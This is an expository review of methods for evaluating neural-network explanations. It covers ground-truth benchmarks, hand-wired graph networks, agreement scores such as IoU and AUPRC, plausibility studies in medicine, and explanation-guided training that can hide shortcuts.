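Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, test the supposed ground truth as if it were the output of an explanation method, which they call Truth. A second imaginary method, Inverse, gives the highest scores to the edges outside the ground truth, and a third gives random scores. For each method, they remove the top-ranked 10% of edges from every graph, train the network a little further on the reduced graphs and measure its accuracy on reduced test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. The extra training gets the network used to graphs with missing edges, so a fall in accuracy reflects lost information rather than unfamiliarity.

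On BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains either a house or a grid, the planted shape accounts for about 6.5% of the edges. Removing the top 10% of Truth's edges sharply lowered accuracy. Random removal lowered it only after 20% of the edges were gone, and removing Inverse's edges didn't lower it. Without the extra training, even removing Inverse's edges lowered accuracy, which would have made the uninformative edges look important.

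Amara and colleagues conclude that the reference answers they tested contain crucial information, but their results on more realistic data support this less well. In every dataset with a reference answer except Benzene, removing random edges hurt performance about as much as removing the reference answer's edges. The researchers suggest that random removal hits a few of the important edges and that the informative edges are strongly correlated, so losing a few is enough to hurt performance. On MNISTbin, which represents handwritten digits as graphs, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point even after most edges were removed. The network may be using the information stored in the nodes instead, which would make a set of edges the wrong kind of reference answer.

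A good result for Truth shows that the network cannot easily replace the information in the marked edges, but the network may not have used all of them. Removing a house also removes its triangle and its square and lowers the graph's average degree, so a network that relied on any one of these would lose accuracy too. An evaluator could separate these possibilities by running the same procedure on the triangle alone and then on the house without its roof. The network used in the final test has also been trained further, so it may have switched to evidence that the original network did not use.

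### Networks with weights set by hand

All these checks are attempts to discover what a trained network has learned. The strictest remedy is to skip training and set every weight by hand, so that the computation is known from the start. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 graph networks this way, each of which detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule. Researchers can similarly compile transformers, the networks behind language models, from known programs.

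The networks work like logic circuits. Each atom starts with its element and its number of attached hydrogens, and each bond with its type. An atom $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ the message $m_{ij}$, and $j$ adds up what it receives:

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^\top W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^\top W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^\top W_e), \qquad z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_i m_{ij}\Big)$$

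The vectors $x_i$, $x_j$ and $e_{ij}$ describe the sender, the receiver and the bond. The operator $\odot$ multiplies their entries one by one, so a message is nonzero only if all three are of the right kind. The constant $b$ sets how many messages are needed. To detect a nitrogen atom bonded to at least four carbons, each carbon sends 1 and $b$ is −3, so four carbons give 1 and three give 0. Further layers combine these results to detect larger patterns, the largest of which needs seven layers.

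The final step has two versions. One outputs the strongest signal from any atom. The other combines the signals so that the output is 1 if the pattern is present anywhere and 0 otherwise. Neither version made any errors on millions of real molecules, including many chosen because they resemble the pattern. Matuszek and colleagues have not proved the networks correct, and they left out patterns with rings, which standard graph networks have difficulty detecting.

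They ran seven explanation methods on molecules that contain the pattern and measured the AUROC of the atoms' importance scores, using the pattern's atoms as the reference answer. The table shows averages over the 14 networks.

| Explanation method | Strongest-signal output | 0-or-1 output |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradients | 0.972 | 0.500 |
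| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Because the computation is known, Matuszek and colleagues could trace many of the failures to their causes. With the 0-or-1 output, a network that has found the pattern is already at its maximum, so a tiny change in the input leaves the output at 1 and the gradient is zero for every atom. Faber and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of saturation. With the other output, the gradient depends only on the strongest signal, so if a molecule contains the pattern twice, one copy gets no credit.

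PGExplainer trains a small network to score each edge from the numbers that the edge's two atoms hold after the last layer of the network being explained. In most of these explained networks, nearly all atoms hold only zeros by then, including many in the pattern, so PGExplainer cannot distinguish relevant edges from irrelevant ones. It did well only on a pattern of three atoms, in which a carbon with one hydrogen has a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. Even there, it learned the shortcut of checking only for the double bond, because the single bond is nearly always present too. It therefore failed on the rare molecules where the single bond was missing.

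The cause of GNNExplainer's failure is less clear. Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 combinations of settings on one molecule with a simple pattern, and none gave a correct explanation.

Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns with the 0-or-1 output. It made the most errors on a pattern with a nitrogen atom at its centre, in about 15% of molecules. The method averages gradients while it scales the whole input by a factor $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1. A message is a product of three scaled quantities, so a nitrogen with four carbons has the value $4\alpha^3 - 3$ before the ReLU. This is below zero at $\alpha = 0.9$, so the ReLU sets it to zero, but it is 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.95$. For a short stretch near the end of the scaling, each of the four carbons affects the output, including one that is not part of the pattern, and that carbon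 can rank above atoms that are.

It is debatable whether this is a mistake. The network has one circuit for nitrogens with three carbons and another for nitrogens with four. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues analyse, the extra carbon activates the four-carbon circuit, which produces the answer. Without that carbon, the three-carbon circuit would produce the same answer. The reference answer marks only the pattern, so it omits the extra carbon even though that carbon took part in the computation. Even complete knowledge of the weights does not settle what counts as the network's evidence when two circuits can produce the same output.

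### The same rule, wired differently

Matuszek and colleagues also built three more networks for the three-atom pattern, all of which give the same 0-or-1 outputs as the original. In the first, the last layer marks a single atom in the middle of the pattern, and PGExplainer explained every molecule perfectly. In the second, the last layer passes the mark on to the neighbouring atoms, and PGExplainer explained only 5% of molecules perfectly. In the third, several extra layers pass redundant messages between all neighbours. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules for the original network, but in only 7.6% of them for this one.

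Its average AUROC was nevertheless 0.97, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would hardly have noticed.

Nearly every method did worse on a network with a more conventional design, which detects both a fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Average AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.79, and only plain gradients produced any perfect rankings, in 3 of 9,999 molecules. One cause was that this network encodes oxygen as a row of zeros, and several methods also use zeros to represent a missing atom. When these methods replaced the oxygen with zeros, the network's input stayed the same, so they gave the oxygen no importance.

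Matuszek and colleagues warn against reading too much into a perfect ranking. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the pattern's atoms from the others, but a user who does not know the answer cannot tell where that threshold is. Suppose the pattern's atoms score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.11 and all others score at most 0.10. The ranking is perfect, yet a user who keeps everything above 0.3 misses one of the pattern's three atoms.

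They also strongly caution against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard. It can show that a method fails, and often why, but its networks are unlike trained ones, and nobody knows how often training produces the kinds of wiring that caused these failures.

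## Scoring agreement and ranking explanation methods

The correct explanations for the molecule networks were known exactly because the networks' builders set every weight. Most evaluators have only a trained network and a set of human annotations, so they score how well each heatmap matches the annotations. Several scores are in common use, and they can rank the same two explanation methods differently.

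### Four scores on one heatmap

Suppose that an image has only 16 pixels and that an annotator has marked the four in bold as the object. An explanation method gives the pixels these values, scaled so that the highest is 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.2 | **1.0** | **0.6** |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | **0.8** | **0.4** |
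| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Write $s_i$ for the value of pixel $i$ and $G$ for the set of annotated pixels.

In the pointing game, this heatmap is a hit because its highest-scoring pixel belongs to $G$. The other pixels' values make no difference, so it would still be a hit if every other bright pixel lay on the background. A method's score is its share of hits over many images. Some programs also count near misses as hits. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, used a common one with a tolerance of 15 pixels.

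The share of importance inside the annotation, which Zhou and colleagues measured for planted cues, uses all the values:

$$\text{Share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} s_i}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{2.8}{4.0} = 0.70$$

If a method also produces negative values, the evaluator has to decide whether to drop them or count their size, and should report which.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard index from the graph benchmarks, applied to regions of an image. The evaluator first turns the heatmap into a region $A_\tau$ by keeping the pixels whose value is at least a threshold $\tau$:

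$$\text{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, four pixels remain, three of them annotated. The remaining and annotated regions together cover five pixels, so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.60. A variant called weakly supervised localisation draws a box around the remaining pixels and counts a success if its IoU with the annotated box is above 0.5. IoU is still used for medical images. *Evaluating Explainability* applies it to heatmaps and lesion locations, and suggests adding levels of reference answer, from precise outlines of the lesion to indirect cues around it.

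The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs only the order of the pixels. The evaluator goes down the list from the highest value to the lowest. After $k$ pixels, the precision $P_k$ is the share of those pixels that are annotated, and the recall $R_k$ is the share of all annotated pixels found so far. The area is

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

In the example, the first, second, fourth and fifth pixels on the list are annotated. The precision at those pixels is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, and each pixel raises the recall by 1/4, so the area is about 0.89.

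The AUROC, which the graph benchmarks use, also depends only on the order of the scores, but it can hide large errors when the object is small. Suppose an object covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and a heatmap's 100 brightest pixels all lie on the background, followed by the object's pixels. The AUROC is 0.99 because the object still outranks nearly all of the background, whereas the AUPRC is 0.31.

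Suppose a second method produces heatmap B, which assigns 1 to three of the annotated pixels and one pixel beside them, and 0 to all the others. In the table, tied pixels enter at the same step.

| Score | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit in three of four ways to break the tie |
| Share of importance | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| IoU at threshold 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| IoU at threshold 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
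| IoU at threshold 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AUPRC | 0.89 | 0.63 |

B is ahead on the share of importance and A on AUPRC. On IoU, the result depends on the threshold.

The scores also differ when a network needs only part of the object. If the network used just the brightest pixel, a correct heatmap would mark only that pixel. It would score a hit in the pointing game and a share of 1, but an IoU of 0.25.

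### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found such a reversal on real data. Aksoy trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of skin lesions. It was right on 91.75% of the test photographs. Aksoy then compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines of the lesions in 500 photographs. Five of the methods had these average scores:

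| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, where it overtook XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over image regions. LIME scores whole patches, and its IoU was the same at all three thresholds, which suggests that its maps were effectively all or nothing, like heatmap B. The other methods fell behind because fewer of their pixels passed the higher thresholds.

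Aksoy reports that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, but that number compares a method's score at one threshold with its area under the IoU curve. It does not measure a change in rank. For Integrated Gradients, the area was 33% below the IoU at a threshold of 0.3 and 203% above the IoU at 0.7, but the method ranked last at all three thresholds.

The last column of the table shows Aksoy's remedy, the area under the curve of IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Because the thresholds span 0.9, a method with a constant IoU gets 0.9 times that IoU, which is why LIME's 0.157 becomes 0.141. These areas are therefore not directly comparable with ordinary IoU scores.

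Using the whole range of thresholds stops an evaluator from choosing a convenient one, but the result still depends on how a method scales its values. Squaring every value in heatmap A keeps the pixels in the same order but lowers its IoU at 0.3 from 0.80 to 0.60 and shrinks the area under the IoU curve. Its AUPRC stays at 0.89, because AUPRC depends only on the order of the pixels. If that order is all that matters to the user, AUPRC is the safer choice.

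An evaluator can also try many thresholds and keep the best one for each method. Nguyen and colleagues did this and chose 0.05 for localisation with both of their methods, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues had fixed theirs at 0.15. Tuning shows each method at its best, but picking the threshold that maximises the score can also inflate that score. The evaluator should therefore choose the threshold on one set of images and report results on another.

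The mix of object sizes also affects the ranking. Aksoy found that on the smallest third of lesions, Grad-CAM ranked sixth and Blur IG, a blurring variant of Integrated Gradients, ranked second. On the largest lesions, Grad-CAM rose to third and Blur IG fell to sixth. Blur IG's area was 0.096 in both groups, while Grad-CAM's rose from 0.046 to 0.171. A single average over all lesions therefore depends on how many large ones the test set contains.

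### Baselines that know nothing about the network

A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless explanation would score. The simplest baseline is a map of random numbers. On average, the fraction of its importance that falls inside the annotation equals the fraction of the image that the annotation covers. Its average hit rate in the pointing game is the same, and its AUPRC is about the same on a large image.

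Zhou and colleagues gave reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles then predicted the label, and a network learned to use them with over 97% accuracy. People often read a network's attention weights, which are numbers inside it, as measures of importance. In this network, the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight. They made up 7.9% of the words, so random weights would have done nearly as well.

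Marking the entire image is an equally simple baseline, and it can beat real methods on large objects. The lesions in Aksoy's largest group each cover at least 14.4% of the photograph. A map that marked the entire photograph would therefore have an IoU of at least 0.144 at every threshold, which gives an area of at least 0.13. Three of the seven methods averaged less than that on these lesions: Guided IG with 0.121, Blur IG with 0.096 and Integrated Gradients with 0.087. The comparison did not include a baseline of this kind, which would have exposed the problem.

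Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a box in the centre is a harder baseline to beat. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) used the localisation score to test a centred box that covers half of the image. All the methods explained the same network, GoogLeNet, on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Localisation errors |
|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 36.9% |
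| Plain gradients | 41.7% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Centre box | 46.3% |
| CAM | 48.1% |
| LRP | 57.8% |
| Whole image | 59.7% |

The centre box did better than two published methods, CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) and LRP (which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time). Even the best method in the table succeeded on only 63.1% of the photographs, compared with 53.7% for the centre box, which is placed without using the photograph's content.

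Dabkowski and Gal also trained an object finder unintentionally. Their method trains a second network to draw a mask around the evidence for a chosen class. When they always supplied the correct class during training, this network learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object. They corrected this by supplying a wrong class 30% of the time and training the network to leave the mask empty in those cases. This made the masks depend on the class, but not necessarily on the classifier. The masks for the classifiers GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar and had nearly the same error rates (36.9% and 36.7%). The two classifiers may rely on the same evidence, or the masking network may have learned to find objects of whichever class it is given.

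A third baseline is the agreement score that the same method gets when the network has random weights, as in the randomisation test. Repeating this with several sets of random weights shows how much the score varies by chance. A method that traces edges will score well even with random weights. Comparing it with a random map or a centre box would not reveal this.

All of these baselines are attempts to estimate $h$ in the small model, the probability that an explanation lands on the annotation when it does not report the network's evidence. Rearranging the formula for the agreement score $A$ gives the faithfulness $q$:

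$$q = \frac{A - h}{r - h}$$

Suppose a method hits the object in 60% of images, and $r$, the share of cases in which the network relied on the object, is estimated at 0.8 from separate experiments. If the method's errors scatter at random and the object covers a quarter of the image, then $h$, the share of errors that hit the object, is 0.25, and $q$, the share of explanations that are faithful, is 0.64. If the errors cluster in the middle of the image and hit the object half the time, as a centre box does, $h$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.33. If the method also hits the object in 60% of images when the network has random weights, $h$ may be 0.6, in which case the score is no evidence of faithfulness.

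The random network usually gives the most relevant estimate because it preserves the method's own tendencies, but it is still only an estimate. A random network can respond to the object when little else is in the picture, as Yona and Greenfeld argued about handwritten digits, and a method's errors on a trained network may fall elsewhere. Also, when $h$ is close to $r$, a small error in either changes $q$ a great deal. Evaluators should therefore report the baseline scores themselves, so that readers can see how much room a method had to do better.

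### What ranking by plausibility selects

The top-ranked method can beat the baselines and still be a poor choice for its users. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* examines the effect of choosing methods by their agreement with annotations. The researchers trained five networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to grade brain tumours in MRI scans. Their average accuracy was 89.5%. The researchers then applied 16 explanation methods to all five networks on 74 test scans, which gave 370 explanations per method. They measured plausibility as the share of importance inside an expert's outline of the tumour.

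The article calls an explanation misleading if its plausibility exceeds the network's probability for the correct grade by a set margin. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to produce a larger number of misleading explanations, with a rank correlation that the article describes as high.

Part of this correlation comes from the definitions, because both quantities depend on plausibility. Suppose a network grades 10 of 100 scans wrongly. A method whose explanations convince people on 30% of scans, regardless of whether the grade is right, will produce about 3 convincing explanations of wrong grades. At 60%, it will produce about 6. But another method could convince people on 59 correctly graded scans and only one wrongly graded scan. It would have the same average plausibility as the 60% method, with far fewer misleading explanations. Based on the data, the 16 methods seem to have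 mostly lacked this ability to convince people mainly when the grade is right.

The team's two earlier studies differ on how closely plausibility tracks correctness. One found no statistical difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical tasks. The other tested 16 explanation methods on brain tumour grading and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability of the correct grade. Even with correlations of that size, many wrong grades have convincing explanations.

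A misleading explanation in this sense can be perfectly faithful. A network needs information from the tumour to grade it as high or low, so a faithful heatmap for a wrong grade may well cover the tumour. The heatmap shows where the evidence was but not how it led to the grade. For this task, higher plausibility may partly reflect greater faithfulness, but the heatmap could still mislead doctors.

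The article acknowledges that its 16 methods differed in faithfulness, so the correlation does not show what would happen among equally faithful methods. Among the five methods with similarly high faithfulness by the team's measure, misleading explanations also increased with plausibility, but five methods are too few for a statistical test. One of the five, Guided Backpropagation, failed the randomisation test, so researchers using a different test of faithfulness might have chosen a different five.

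The researchers also tested whether methods that score well on one task score well on another, by comparing the average plausibility of 12 methods on the brain scans with their plausibility on knee scans, in which a network had to detect lesions. The article describes the correlation as moderate and concludes that plausibility may not carry over to other networks or tasks. However, a moderate correlation means that the brain results partly predicted the knee results.

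Plausibility was significantly lower on the knee scans than on the brain scans. The knee networks were right only 69.8% of the time, so they may have relied on the lesion less often, which would lower even a faithful method's score. The brain networks were also three-dimensional and the knee networks two-dimensional, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the network. Evaluators who need a method for knee scans should test it on those scans rather than rely on the brain results.

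### Evidence that a method can do well on both

Choosing methods for their plausibility would matter less if the most plausible methods were also the most faithful. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, found some evidence that they are for text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify film reviews by sentiment, voice assistant requests by intent, and newsgroup posts by topic. They compared six explanation methods: Shapley values, LIME, two based on gradients and two based on attention weights.

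Lu and Ma measured faithfulness by replacing the words that a method ranked highest with a meaningless filler and observing how much the model's confidence fell. They measured plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of the words with one produced by GPT-4, a large language model. Shapley values and LIME generally scored best on both. Lu and Ma conclude that the two qualities can be complementary and that developers could optimise explanation methods for both at once.

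The result on plausibility looks weaker when compared with a random baseline. Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on the film reviews and voice commands. But these texts averaged seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words from the same text would have about half of their words in common. Over the full ranking of words, all the methods correlated only weakly with GPT-4's ranking.

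The reference answers also come from GPT-4 rather than from people. Lu and Ma checked its rankings against a single researcher's on 74 to 86 texts per model and task, for the two tasks with short texts. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, which is good agreement, but with only one person. Shapley values and LIME both work by removing words, so a faithfulness test that replaces words may favour them.

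GPT-4 received only the text and the label, so its rankings could not depend on how BERT or RoBERTa had reached their outputs. Lu and Ma still ran the faithfulness tests on these rankings. For each method, they averaged the logarithm of the ratio of the model's confidence after the replacement to its confidence before, so a more negative number means a larger fall. On the newsgroup posts with BERT, Shapley values scored −5.97, LIME −3.51 and GPT-4 −3.27. The gradient and attention methods, which all used BERT's internals, scored only −0.63 to −2.23.

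GPT-4 acted as an object finder for text, and it did well because these models mostly rely on words that a reader would also pick. This corresponds to an $r$ close to 1 in the small model. Plausible explanations will then usually be faithful too, and the study is good evidence that plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict on ordinary tasks like these. However, the study did not include a model known to rely on a shortcut, such as the country name in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review. For such a model, GPT-4 would still choose the words a reader would pick, so its explanation would be wrong.

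### How plausible explanations affect users

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also examines whether plausible explanations make doctors more likely to follow an AI system. It draws on a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and classified the tumours as high or low grade. For each scan, they gave an initial opinion, saw the system's grade with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement.

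| Final decision | Number of decisions | Mean rating of heatmap | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the system | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Disagrees with the system | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The difference was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for how easy each scan was. The article concludes that plausible explanations lead doctors to agree more often.

The researchers themselves call agreement a weak indicator of trust. Because there were only two possible grades, a surgeon who ignored the system would still often match its grade, and the study could not distinguish these cases from real acceptance. The researchers think including these cases made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was, provided that surgeons who ignored the system gave similar ratings in both groups.

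Influence could also run in the other direction, because a surgeon who had already graded a tumour as high might judge a heatmap more favourably if it came with the same grade. The adjustment for easy scans does not rule this out. Adjusting for each surgeon's first opinion, which the study recorded, would have helped. A stronger test would randomly assign more and less plausible heatmaps to the same predictions.

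Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make correct decisions. They showed 320 members of the public an image with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the network's confidence. Others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class, and others saw the output of a salient-object detector, a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the network that produced the label.

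| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The differences among the three kinds of heatmap on ImageNet were not statistically significant. A heatmap unrelated to the network's decision was about as useful as one computed from it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because heatmaps often highlight only the main object, whether the network is right or wrong. For dog breeds, they mark a broad area of the dog's body rather than the feature that distinguishes the breed.

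These accuracies come from a deliberately difficult set of images. The network was wrong on two thirds of them, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool it, so always answering "no" would have been right about 67% of the time. For unaltered ImageNet photographs in their normal proportions, the researchers estimated that the network alone, accepting its own labels above a confidence threshold, was right 80.8% of the time, and that people who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time. All three heatmap groups did better, reaching up to 88.8%. Heatmaps can therefore help, but the group that saw the detector's output benefited too, so the gain is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

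Nguyen and colleagues tested whether agreement scores predict usefulness by correlating each heatmap's score with how often participants judged that image correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. A correlation of 0.22 means that the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations for the other three combinations of method and dataset ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

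These numbers probably understate the true relationship, because as few as two people judged some of the images with a given kind of heatmap, which makes accuracy on a single image very noisy. The analysis also covered only photographs that the network had labelled correctly. A heatmap that makes people accept the label raises their accuracy on such photographs, which favours plausible explanations, yet the scores still predicted little. These correlations don't show whether explanations with higher scores would help people catch the network's mistakes. Testing that would require many explanation methods and photographs that the network gets wrong.

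## Training a model so that its explanations match annotations

In explanation-guided training, developers penalise a network during training when its explanations differ from the annotations, hoping that it will stop using shortcuts. Unlike choosing among explanation methods, this changes the network itself. Agreement becomes a literal target because the training program adjusts millions of weights to improve it.

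### The loss and its first tests

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Explanation-guided training adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}\big(E(f,x), M\big)$$

The first term compares the network's output $f(x)$ with the correct label $y$. The second grows with the distance between the explanation $E(f,x)$ and the annotation $M$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Gradient descent requires computing how the explanation changes when the weights change, so developers mostly use gradients or Grad-CAM as the explanation.

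The best-known version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their annotation marks the parts of the input that should not matter, with $M_d = 1$ for an irrelevant pixel $d$ and 0 otherwise. They penalise the squared gradient at those pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{d} \Big(M_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_k\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the network's predicted probability for class $k$. They did not also require large gradients at the relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be. They argue that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then constraining the explanations should change what it does.

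Ross and colleagues tested this by adding a small grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got only 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on pictures without squares. A penalty on the squares closed the gap. In another test, either of two rules about the colours of a tiny image gave the right label, and the network always learned the rule about the corners. When the researchers penalised the corners, it learned the other rule.

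The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Developers usually tune such settings on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it will look better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equal.

### How the penalty can fall while the shortcut stays

The penalty depends only on the slope at the training examples, and a slope describes the effect of a tiny change. A network can therefore be flat at every training example and still respond strongly to a large change. A made-up network with three weights shows how training produces such a network.

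Suppose that each image consists of two numbers, $o$ for the object and $s$ for a shortcut. In the training data both always equal the label, which is +1 or −1. The network is

$$f(o,s) = c\,o + a\,s + b\,s^3$$

For every training example, the squared-error prediction loss is $(a+b+c-1)^2$ and the slope in $s$ is $a+3b$, so the penalty is $(a+3b)^2$. Suppose the network starts out using only the shortcut, with $a=1$ and $b=c=0$.

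1. The predictions are perfect, so only the penalty changes the weights. Lowering $b$ flattens the slope three times as fast as lowering $a$, so gradient descent mostly lowers $b$. One step of the right size brings the slope to exactly zero.
2. The output for an example labelled +1 has now dropped to 0.6. To correct this, the prediction loss raises all three weights equally.
3. The increase tilts the curve again and the penalty flattens it again, until both terms reach zero.

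| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output when $o=s=+1$ | Slope in $s$ | Slope in $o$ | Output when $o=+1$, $s=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After one step | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| End | 1.07 | −0.36 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.43 |

At the end of training, a gradient explanation assigns all importance to the object. Yet when the object and the shortcut conflict, the output is negative, so the network still relies on the shortcut. The steep part of the curve now lies between $s=-1$ and $s=+1$, where there are no training examples.

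The same loss can also work as intended. If all three weights start at zero, training ends with $a=0.43$, $b=-0.14$ and $c=0.71$, and the network follows the object when the cues disagree. Without the penalty, it would have followed the shortcut from the same starting point. The penalty therefore corrects the decision in this run but hides the problem in the other. Both runs end with perfect predictions, zero penalty and a heatmap entirely on the object, so only an image with conflicting cues distinguishes them.

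Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, observed this bending in a real network. They trained it on points with two coordinates, where the second was a shortcut, and penalised the gradient with respect to the shortcut. The boundary between the classes ran nearly parallel to the shortcut's axis at every training point, as intended, but curved elsewhere. They also proved, for a simple family of models, that the output can still change with the shortcut even if the gradient is zero at every training point, unless the model is very smooth.

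Developers can make a network smoother by penalising large weights, but this also makes it less sensitive to useful evidence. Heo and colleagues report an example from skin cancer detection. About half of the harmless lesions in the data had a coloured patch beside them, and an ordinary network treated the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. With a gradient penalty on the patch, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%.

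Their remedy is to search during training for the change to the irrelevant pixels that most worsens the prediction, and to train the network to give the right label despite that change. On a difficult version of the digit test, accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 67.6% with the altered pixels and 96.9% with both.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the steepest slope in a whole neighbourhood of each training example:

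$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|M\odot\nabla_x f(x+M\odot\xi)\big\|$$

The search changes only the irrelevant pixels, by an amount $\xi$ of at most $\epsilon$. In the three-weight network, a neighbourhood that stretched from $s=-1$ to $s=+1$ would include the bend, so the slope could be zero throughout only if $a$ and $b$ were zero. The output would then depend only on the object. Ghitu and colleagues tested their method on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves whose backgrounds were correlated with the diagnosis. Accuracy on the worse of the two groups was 53% with ordinary training, 65% with the penalty at single points and 82% with the best neighbourhood version.

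### Better heatmaps without better performance

In a study of chest X-rays, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) did not find that the networks whose heatmaps improved most also performed best when the shortcut stopped working. They had expected this pattern, which should appear if guided training works by making the network use the right evidence.

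One of their tasks was to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or the back. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from one direction, and in the test data the pattern was reversed. A network that relied on the direction would therefore do worse than chance. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the overlap (IoU) of gradient heatmaps with the boxes.

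| Training method | AUC on reversed data | Overlap with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a similar gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pixels outside the boxes shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

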